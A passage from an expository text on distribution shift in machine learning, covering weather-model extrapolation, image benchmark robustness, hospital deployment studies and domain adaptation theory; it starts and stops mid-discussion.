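The factor in brackets is the design effect. With 1,000 patients at each of 10 hospitals and a correlation of only 0.05, it is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51. The 10,000 patients therefore provide about as much information about average performance across hospitals as 196 independent patients would.

Adding patients at the same ten hospitals achieves almost nothing, because the effective sample size can't rise above k/ρ, which is 200, no matter how many are added. But if the researchers spread the original 10,000 patients over 100 hospitals, with 100 at each, the design effect falls to about 6 and the effective sample size rises to about 1,680. Roughly the same correction applies when no failures have been observed. No failures among 10,000 independent patients would put the failure rate below 0.03%, but with an effective sample of 196 the bound is about 1.5%.

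The calculation treats the ten hospitals as a random sample of the hospitals where the model will be used. If they are all large teaching hospitals in one country, no formula will give the error rate at a rural clinic. But someone who only wants to know how the model performs at those ten hospitals can use all 10,000 patients as the sample size.

### Beyond the edge of the data

Because of underspecification, a close fit to the training examples does not determine how a model behaves on other inputs. Far outside the range of those examples, the form of the model's predictions comes from its architecture, meaning the kind of mathematical function it is.

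Three models can closely fit many examples of y = x² with x between 0 and 10, yet give very different predictions at x = 20, where the correct value is 400. A decision tree divides the inputs into ranges and predicts the average training label in each. Since 20 falls into the last range, the tree predicts slightly less than 100. Many neural networks use units whose output is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, so the network's output is a chain of straight pieces. If the last piece has a slope of about 20 and continues past x = 10, the network predicts about 300. A quadratic formula predicts 400, but only because someone chose the right form. More examples between 0 and 10 will not bring the tree or the network much nearer to 400. They fix the curve's height and slope at x = 10, but can't determine whether it keeps bending after that. If the quantity levelled off at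 100 beyond x = 10, the tree would be the most accurate of the three.

Weather forecasting allows a large practical comparison because some systems solve physical equations and others learn from past weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases from 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a location broke its record for that calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records alone, counting each grid cell and time separately. The AI models mostly forecast temperature and wind better than HRES, a leading physics-based system, when all weather was included, but HRES forecast the records better at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap.

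Zhang and colleagues think the likely reason is that HRES uses physical equations that also apply outside past conditions. The training objective may also contribute. The AI models they tested were typically trained to minimise squared error, which favours forecasts near the average of the possible outcomes. That alone would make their forecasts of extremes milder, even if the training data included plenty of extreme examples. A better test of extrapolation is to train the same model with and without the extremes.

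### Removing the strongest hurricanes

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather six hours ahead and then uses its own forecast as the next input. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is missing from the record. Tropical cyclones, called hurricanes in the Atlantic, range from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger ones have lower air pressure at the centre.

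The team started with global weather data from 1979 to 2015 and made four reduced training sets. The first left out every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed 25% of the data and, roughly, all storms of Category 3 and above. The second was the same size, but the team removed random samples without strong storms instead. The other two each left out strong storms in only one ocean basin. The team trained five networks on the full set and five on each reduced set, using different random starting values, and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

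| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Full set | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random 25% removed, all strong storms kept | About as good as with the full set |
| Strong storms removed everywhere | Far too weak |
| Strong storms removed from the Western Pacific only | Some skill in the Western Pacific, but less than with the full set |
| Strong storms removed from the North Atlantic only | Some skill in the North Atlantic, but less than with the full set |

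The second and third rows compare training sets of the same size but different variety. Only the networks trained without any strong storms failed to predict one.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. When networks had strong storms in their training data, nearly all their forecasts showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, the threshold the researchers used for Category 5, although about a day late. Without strong storms in training, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. When the researchers started forecasts from storms already stronger than any in this smaller training set, the networks predicted that the storms would weaken towards the range of the training data.

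A forecaster would have had no warning of this. The networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker storms and on the tracks of the strong ones. But they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm in place of a devastating one, and their output gave no sign of a problem. This silent failure is particularly dangerous because people may decide not to evacuate.

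The results were more encouraging when networks had seen strong storms, but only in other ocean basins. These networks still forecast intensification for every storm tested, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. But the transfer worked only between similar storms. All the training sets included deep low-pressure systems from outside the tropics, and these did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them and their winds relate differently to pressure. So an event can be new to a model even when a single variable, such as pressure, is well within the range of its training data.

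Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic balance between wind and pressure. They did not near the storm centre, but forecasts from the networks trained on the full data were no better. Missing examples therefore seem a more likely cause of the failure than a missing physical law. The team tested only one model, chosen partly because newer ones cost much more to train. They expected other AI weather models to have the same limitation, but did not show it.

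### Later tests of extrapolation

In April 2024, Dubai had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the highest value for that area in the training data of two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, was 33 mm. Both models still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that the models had learned from similar, stronger storms in other parts of the world. To test this, they capped the rainfall of similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm in the training data, left the data for Dubai unchanged, and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm, but its global accuracy hardly changed.

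This is good evidence that the forecast depended on storms elsewhere. It is less conclusive about whether GraphCast can extrapolate, because the extra training also taught it that such storms never bring heavy rain, which could have suppressed any ability to do so. The team acknowledge that an unambiguous test would require training from scratch, which was too expensive. They also found that GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm for five other storms that brought about 90 mm or more, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. A few extreme examples don't guarantee that a model will learn to predict such events, partly because these models tend to smooth out small, intense features.

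Newer models forecast cyclones much better in some respects. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) compared models that produce many possible forecasts with a leading physics-based system that does the same. The AI model FGN predicted storm positions better for about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025, but it still tended to underestimate peak winds. The training data contained strong storms, so these results don't show whether such models can extrapolate from weaker ones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that WeatherNext Cyclones, a global model whose training data included a dedicated cyclone database, predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. This result fits the view that a model needs good examples of the events that matter.

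The best evidence of extrapolation comes from StormGen, a model with a different task. It generates possible continuations of a rainstorm from its first hours. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), who built the model, removed 96 stretches of data with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017, and generated 32 continuations for each. For a typical removed storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. StormGen overestimated Harvey's rainfall, with a median 24-hour forecast of 268 mm in two watersheds near Houston, compared with 168 mm in the reference data.

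According to the 2025 hurricane study, no generative model had yet been shown to realistically produce storms beyond those in its training data. StormGen has since produced such storms, but Tsao and colleagues gave it a setting for requesting an extreme storm. An engineer can use that setting to test a flood barrier, but a forecaster has to know whether today's ordinary-looking rain will turn into an extreme storm. FourCastNet failed to predict this when its training data contained no strong storms.

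## How far does performance fall outside the training data?

Measured performance drops by only a point or two in some cases and falls to chance in others. Image classification has the longest record because researchers have built new test sets for old benchmarks and run hundreds of existing models on them.

### Rebuilding a famous test set

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers on 10,000 new photographs, collected to match the original test set as closely as possible. The photographs came from the same website, Flickr, and had been uploaded in about the same years. Workers on the same crowdsourcing platform followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most models. The model that did best on the original test set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about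 five years of progress in the field.

There are three possible explanations, which Recht and colleagues separated by splitting the difference between the old and new test losses. Let S and S′ be the old and new test sets, and D and D′ the distributions behind them. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The last bracket is sampling luck. With 10,000 photographs, luck moves a score by more than 2 points less than once in 10,000 times, so it can't explain a fall of 11. The first bracket is overfitting to the test set. Researchers had tuned their models against the same photographs for almost ten years, and later models might have improved only on those. If so, later models should have gained little on the new photographs. In fact they gained slightly more there than on the old ones:

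new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The order of the models also stayed almost the same. The remaining explanation is a real difference between the two distributions, which the team had worked hard to avoid. When they kept only the easiest photographs from their pool of candidates, the models' scores returned almost exactly to their original levels. Small decisions about which photographs to keep had therefore lowered the models' scores by more than ten points. Later experiments found that people classify both sets about equally well.

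### Changing more than the photographs

ImageNet mostly shows objects in their usual places and the usual way up. For *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), paid workers photographed objects in their own homes, following instructions that randomized the background, rotation and viewpoint. A chair might be lying on its side on a bed. ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those shared classes, the leading models' accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

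Some of that loss may have come from how the test was run. Borji objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that Barbu and colleagues had tested models meant to name a single object on cluttered scenes containing several. Cropping each photograph to the target object would be fairer. A substantial drop remained after allowing for such problems, but the figure of 40 to 45 points probably overstates the effect of unusual angles and backgrounds.

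*WILDS* (2020) covers applications where shift occurs naturally, rather than household objects. The table shows results for six of its ten datasets with ordinary training.

| Task | What is new | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Another hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identifying animals from automatic cameras | Other cameras | 47.0 (F1 score) | 31.0 |
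| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Finding heads of wheat in photographs | Fields on another continent | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Spotting toxic comments | Worst-served group, not the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Completing method and class names in code | Other software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |

These drops are larger than usual because the WILDS team chose datasets with large losses and left out others with small ones. A model may also do worse in a new place because the task is harder there. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and crowded wheat heads are hard for any model to tell apart. To account for this, where they had enough data, the team trained a second model on a mixture of old and new conditions and tested both models on the same new images. The wheat and satellite rows use this comparison, so difficulty alone can't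 explain those gaps. The tissue row compares different slides, so it is less certain.

The same check can also show that distribution shift is not the cause of poor performance. In records of New York police stops, models predicted much less accurately for some racial groups and places than for others. Training on just those groups did not help, so the researchers concluded that the data about them were noisier.

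One distribution shift can worsen the effect of another. In the satellite data, performance differences between regions appeared only in tests on later years, so testing for region and year separately would have missed them.

### Where current models stand

Image models have become much better at these tests. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a model trained on 5.4 billion captioned images from the web. The model classifies a photograph by choosing the class name that matches it best, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. It scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 80.2% on the rebuilt set, a drop of 5.2 points, which is about half that of the best model in 2019. On ObjectNet it scored 88.2% when choosing among only the 113 shared classes, and 79.0% when choosing among all 313.

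Shift can still matter for photographs. A model trained on billions of web images has probably seen plenty of chairs on their sides, so ObjectNet is less of a shift for it than for a model trained only on ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues foresaw the related problem of test images ending up in training sets, and put a thin red border around each image so that people could find copies.

Recent image models with similar scores on familiar photographs can differ much more on unfamiliar ones. *DINOv3* (2025) compares image models by training a simple classifier on top of each, using ImageNet's examples. DINOv3 and its predecessor DINOv2 scored 88.4% and 87.3% on ImageNet, but 79.0% and 66.4% on ObjectNet.

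Today's general-purpose systems also lose accuracy on less familiar material. *AdaLoop* (2026) includes a test of 24 visual puzzle tasks, such as completing jigsaws and folding shapes, with one set of questions labeled in-distribution and another labeled out-of-distribution. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the first set and 80.6% on the second, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3% and 48.7%. None of these models had trained specifically for the tasks, so the benchmark's labels may not match what was in their training data. Part of the gap may also be due to harder questions in the second set.

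### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined how general the regular pattern in the rebuilt ImageNet results was. The team trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line.

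The line is straight only if the axes are stretched near 0% and 100%. In ordinary percentages it can't be straight everywhere. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.69 and an offset of −72.7, which would give a model with 40% accuracy a score below zero. Miller and colleagues therefore used the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, Φ⁻¹, which turns percentages into numbers without upper or lower limits. The relation is then

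Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

where a and b depend on the shift. The fit explained 99.6% of the variation for the rebuilt ImageNet set and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. It was looser for animal photographs from new cameras, at 88% for pretrained models and 54% for models trained from scratch.

Existing theory had not predicted this. It only bounds the difference between the two accuracies by a measure of the distance between the two distributions, and for realistic shifts that distance is so large that the bound allows almost any result.

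If accuracy after a shift rises linearly with ordinary test accuracy, a developer can choose between models by their ordinary test scores, because the better model will also be better after the shift. Both may still be far too inaccurate to use. More of the same training data also improves accuracy after the shift only as much as the line predicts. When Miller and colleagues trained models on between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10, more data raised accuracy on both the ordinary test and the shifted data, but the models did not rise above the line.

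### Effective robustness

A model that scores higher on shifted data may simply be a better model in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, wanted to credit a method with robustness only if it did more than that. They fitted a curve β to ordinary models, giving the shifted accuracy to expect from a given familiar accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above the curve:

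ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(familiar accuracy of f)

Suppose ordinary models with 80% accuracy usually fall to 68% under a shift, and those with 90% usually fall to 80%. A model that falls from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and one that falls from 90% to 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data.

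The example also shows why effective robustness is not enough on its own. A method can raise it by lowering accuracy on familiar data more than on shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a method is applied to a given model. In a test on neighbouring video frames, networks trained against adversarial inputs had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. For one common architecture, however, their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, meaning they were less accurate on the shifted data than the ordinary network.

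Across 204 models, most techniques said to improve robustness had almost no effect on natural shifts. Resistance to artificial changes such as added noise only weakly predicted how well a model handled new photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but on most of the dataset shifts this raised accuracy only a percentage point or two above what a model's accuracy on the original test data predicted. One network trained on 300 million images scored slightly below that prediction.

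Models have improved by this measure since then. The Perception Encoder scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 80.2% on the rebuilt set, where the 2019 formula predicts about 75%. That is a gain of around 5 points, though the prediction extends the formula slightly beyond the most accurate model of 2019.

### Where the line breaks

The tissue slides from WILDS are the clearest exception. Miller and colleagues found models that all scored about 95% at familiar hospitals but anywhere from 50% to 95% at a new one. The task is to say whether a patch contains tumour, so 50% is no better than guessing. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and some models evidently depended on those details. The spread remained after averaging ten training runs of each model, so random seeds explain only part of it. A pathologist choosing a model by its accuracy at familiar hospitals would have had almost no protection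 against picking one that was useless at a new one.

A line can also hold on average while failing for some of the cases. Suppose that as models' ordinary scores rise, their accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on four-fifths of the shifted images and falls from 60% to 40% on the rest. Overall accuracy still rises, from 76% to 80%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shift benchmarks for groups like this. They found subsets, sometimes more than half of the shifted test set, where models with better ordinary scores did worse. So a line in overall accuracy doesn't show that shortcuts which help on familiar data and hurt elsewhere are rare.

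Measured performance also depends on which data developers hold out for testing. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests filters that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous information or instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email for an AI agent to read. Each filter is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. Fomin used 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total. When the test prompts came from datasets that were also in the training data, the AUC was 0.997. When Fomin left one dataset out of training at a time and tested on it, the combined AUC was 0.912.

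The drop in AUC from 0.997 to 0.912 means that the filter rates a random harmless prompt as more suspicious than a random malicious one almost 9% of the time, up from 0.3%. Some of the change may come from combining the scores of separately trained classifiers, which may not share a scale, but accuracy on individual datasets fell as well. On ordinary business emails from Enron, false alarms rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the filter had not trained on other Enron emails. Across the six datasets that allowed this comparison, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 points.

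A likely cause of the gap is that many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a filter can label a prompt correctly by recognising its source. A second classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. However, the gap was also large on mixed datasets, and removing the 14 most suspicious features hardly changed it, so Fomin doesn't claim to have shown that these shortcuts cause it. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points of AUC across four language models. Results were also unpredictable. On one dataset of attacks on agents, the filter built on one model caught 98.9% of the attacks and the filter built on another caught none.

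### Does passing one shifted test predict passing another?

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used at most 128 examples from one dataset and tested the models on seven others, in each of which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Model, after training on SNLI | SNLI (familiar) | SciTail | PAWS |
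|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 96.1% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 98.0% | 60.7% | 69.6% |

OPT appears more robust than OLMo2 when the only test is SciTail, which consists of science questions. But the ranking reverses when the only test is PAWS, where sentence pairs share most of their words and OPT does no better than guessing.

Good models tend to do well on every test set, which could make the sets look more closely related than they are. To account for this, Boglioni and colleagues measured each model repeatedly during fine-tuning, predicted its score on each shifted test set from its score on the familiar one, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score, as in effective robustness. They then checked whether these differences rose and fell together for pairs of shifted test sets. The same pair could be positively related for one model and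 negatively related for another, with no clear trend by model size. The experiments cover one task and small amounts of training data, so the pattern may be more consistent on other tasks.

Robots can face changes in conditions during a task as well as before it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot-control models on eight simulated tabletop tasks, with 22 kinds of change made before the task began and 20 made during it. Success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% under normal conditions, but fell to between 33.9% and 71.2% with changes made beforehand and between 35.3% and 81.8% with changes made during the task. Some robots kept reaching for an object after it had been removed, or moved in almost the same way when the instruction was replaced with nonsense.

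A robot may cope with a change made before a task starts but not with a similar change during it, or the reverse. The model LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the container was in a new position from the start, but only 29.2% when the container moved during the task. When the camera changed instead, the success rate was 6.3% for changes made beforehand and 60.8% for changes during the task. This may be because a robot that has already seen the scene properly can finish with a worse view.

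Combined changes caused the largest losses. Five models had success rates of 70% to 99% when each of two changes was made separately. If the failures were independent, every model should have succeeded at least about 63% of the time with both changes, but all five scored between 9% and 13%. That similarity is a little suspicious, because succeeding at only one of the eight tasks would give a score of 12.5%. The combination may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible for any model, so this result is weaker evidence about robustness than the results for the separate changes.

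### Can the fall be predicted without labels?

A hospital that installs a model has plenty of new scans but few confirmed diagnoses, so it would help to estimate accuracy from the scans alone. One simple method uses the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right on 90% of familiar cases. The developer finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed, say 0.7, and then counts how many of the new cases exceed it. If 75% do, the estimated accuracy at the new hospital is 75%. This works as long as the model becomes less confident when it becomes less accurate. Another method measures how often different models agree on the new cases.

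*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each method ranked the models from best to worst. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means that worse models tend to rank higher. The paper counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

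| Shifted data | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models | Methods above 0.7, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Animals from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, worst-served group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificial corruption, which earlier studies had mostly used to test them. They did worst on groups for which a shortcut leads the model to the wrong answer. In a set of celebrity portraits, most blond people in the training data are women, so models often decide with high confidence that a blond man isn't blond. The confidence scores therefore don't reveal the error. Agreement between models has the same weakness, because models that share a shortcut agree on the wrong answer.

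Agreement failed completely on the tissue slides, the dataset on which Miller and colleagues found no line. So the methods work best where ordinary test scores already rank models roughly correctly, and are least reliable where they are most needed. Even a correct ranking can't be used to tell how far performance will fall. There is still no good substitute for labelling some local cases before relying on a model at a new site.

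### What happened in hospitals

Medical models can also perform worse at hospitals they weren't trained on. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, using about 158,000 X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network trained on images from two of them, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health, reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two, but 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana.

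The difference in disease rates explains much of this. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Rating patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient counted as more likely to be ill, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. Networks could also tell the two hospitals apart more than 99.9% of the time, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. As with the datasets of malicious prompts, the source of an example had become a clue to its label. No patient was harmed, since this was an experiment on old images, but the combined test score would have looked excellent to a buyer.

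Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early antibiotics save lives. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when outside researchers tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

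| At the alert level studied | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| With sepsis, and an alert | 843 |
| With sepsis, but no alert | 1,709 |
| With an alert, but no sepsis | 6,128 |

The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one in eight of its alerts was correct. Staff get no sign of the failure when the model misses a patient, and they may start to ignore every alert when so many are false. The benefit was also small, because all but 183 of the patients it caught received antibiotics in time anyway.

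It is hard to say how much of the fall in performance was due to distribution shift. Michigan's patients and record-keeping differed from those of the hospitals that supplied Epic's data, but the researchers also defined sepsis differently from Epic. A model can score better in its developer's tests because the developer chose an easier target to predict. The low score matters to a hospital deciding whether to use the model, whatever its cause.

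Google's screening system for diabetic eye disease had a different problem in Thailand, where it often gave no result. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and had previously waited weeks for a specialist to read the pictures. The system could read them within minutes and had matched specialists in laboratory tests. But it rejected pictures that were too dark or blurred, including about 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly.

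Refusing a poor image is much safer than guessing, and here nobody could mistake a refusal for a healthy result. But the protocol sent patients with rejected images to a specialist at another hospital, even when a nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. This could mean a long journey and a day without pay, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections also caused queues. The study examined whether the clinics could supply images the system could use, and did not measure the system's accuracy.

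*Real-Time Diabetic Retinopathy Screening by Deep Learning in a Multisite National Screening Programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) later measured accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites and found that it had carried over well. The system identified 91.4% of the patients whose sight was in danger, while specialists reading the same images identified 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. Since these were ordinary patients in real clinics, a model can keep its accuracy outside the laboratory if the images are good enough to read.

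*Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger success, among 463,094 women screened for breast cancer at 12 sites in Germany. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The AI system marked scans it classified as clearly normal, warned radiologists if they had passed a scan it rated highly suspicious, and left the rest unmarked. Radiologists who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests. They could choose when to use the system, so the women were not randomly assigned to the two groups, although the analysis adjusted for known differences. The study tested radiologists and the system together, so it doesn't show how the model would have done alone.

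## Can training make a model robust to shift?

Developers who expect distribution shift can change the training data, the loss function or the finished model. Each method assumes that something stays the same after the shift, and can make a model worse if that assumption is wrong. Researchers usually call the conditions behind the training data the "source domain" and the conditions of use the "target domain". In domain adaptation, the developer has labelled source examples and some unlabelled target inputs. In domain generalisation, the developer has no target data, but usually has data from several sources, such as several hospitals.

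### What no method can guarantee

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make adaptation possible: the inputs have similar distributions in both domains, a single classifier of the chosen type does well in both, and the shift is pure covariate shift. They proved that, without labelled target examples, no method is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions.

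Assuming covariate shift helps little where the training and deployment data don't overlap. If a car's training images all come from daytime and its deployment images all come from night, any labelling of the night images is consistent with the training data. Ben-David and colleagues also showed that reweighting training examples to resemble the deployment data can greatly help on one task and badly hurt on another, even when the developer has exactly the same data for both, so the developer can't tell from the data whether reweighting will help.

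Even under stronger assumptions, domain adaptation can require too many examples to be practical. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But they also found settings in which most of the examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often cheap to collect.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

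Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on target error. For any classifier h from a chosen class of models,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

An ordinary held-out test estimates source error. The divergence d measures how much the two domains differ with respect to this class of models. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of the inputs in each domain, and d is twice the largest gap between those shares across all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can reach.

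To prove the bound, let h* be the model with the lowest combined source and target error. Wherever h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the models disagree on target inputs. That rate is at most ½d above their rate of disagreement on source inputs, which is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*. The source and target errors of h* add up to λ. With finite samples, the bound has one more term, which shrinks as the developer collects more unlabelled inputs.

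A developer can estimate d without target labels by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If its average error rate is e, then ½d is roughly 1 − 2e. So d is zero when the classifier can only guess (e = 0.5), and ½d is 0.8 when it is wrong 10% of the time. In the second case, a model with 5% source error and a λ of 2% has a guaranteed target error of at most 87%, which is too loose to be useful. For hospitals as easy to tell apart as those in the pneumonia study, the bound would allow almost any error.

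Nobody can measure λ without target labels. For example, if the labels for cats and dogs are swapped, d is zero and source error may be zero, but λ is 1 because any model that classifies a picture correctly before the swap gets it wrong afterwards.

### Making two domains look alike

The bound suggests training a network to learn features that look the same in both domains, which would reduce d, while keeping source error low. In domain-adversarial training, one network extracts features and a second predicts which domain they came from. The first learns to extract features that make those predictions less accurate. This can help with covariate shift when the domains differ in irrelevant details, such as the tint of a scanner's images.

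It can also destroy the information that made adaptation possible. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a one-dimensional example. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. The rule "1 if x is between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both domains. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both sets fill the range from 0 to 1, so they match perfectly, but the label is now 1 in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target. Every classifier's errors in the two domains then add up to 100%, so reducing source error increases target error. The transformation reduced d to 0 but raised λ from 0 to 1.

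Zhao and colleagues also proved that matching features forces errors when the classes have different frequencies in the two domains. Suppose 34% of one hospital's X-rays show pneumonia and 1% of another's do. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the model must predict pneumonia equally often at both. Whatever that rate is, the model's error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 33 percentage points.

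### Reweighting the training examples

Importance weighting addresses covariate shift by making some training examples count more than others. Each example has the weight

w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, explain why this works. In the average training loss, each input counts in proportion to p_train(x). Multiplying by w(x) cancels p_train(x) and leaves p_deploy(x), so the weighted training loss equals the expected loss in deployment. For label shift, the weights use the frequencies of the labels instead.

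Suppose a developer has 950 images taken by day and 50 taken at night, and half the images in deployment will be night ones. Reweighting gives each night image a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and each day image a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how much information remains after reweighting. Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is about 5,263, so the 1,000 images carry about as much information as 190 equally weighted ones. Collecting ten times as many day images would raise this only to 199, while adding 50 night images would raise it to 362. If the training set has no night images, p_train is zero for them and reweighting is impossible.

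A few heavily weighted examples can make training unstable. One remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of ½, the effective sample in the example rises to about 718, but night images make up only 19% of the weighted total instead of half. Kimura and Hino describe this as accepting some bias in exchange for stability. The developer also has to estimate w(x) from data, and the estimates are much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart, which is when the weights matter most.

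Deep networks have a different problem, which is that importance weights can lose their effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected the networks early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation between the weights and the share of images that a network labelled as dogs.

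A simple model has to make some errors, and the importance weights determine which errors count most. A large network can fit every training example, which leaves no errors for the weights to trade off. Once it classifies every example correctly, further training depends mostly on the positions of the examples closest to the boundary, which the weights don't change. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of this pattern, and a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found it. Byrd and Lipton could restore part of the weights' influence with an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters. But the strength of the correction then depended on the size of the penalty, and there is no obvious way to choose the right size.

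### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does not need an estimate of the deployment distribution. The developer chooses a set 𝒬 of distributions that might occur and trains for the worst of them:

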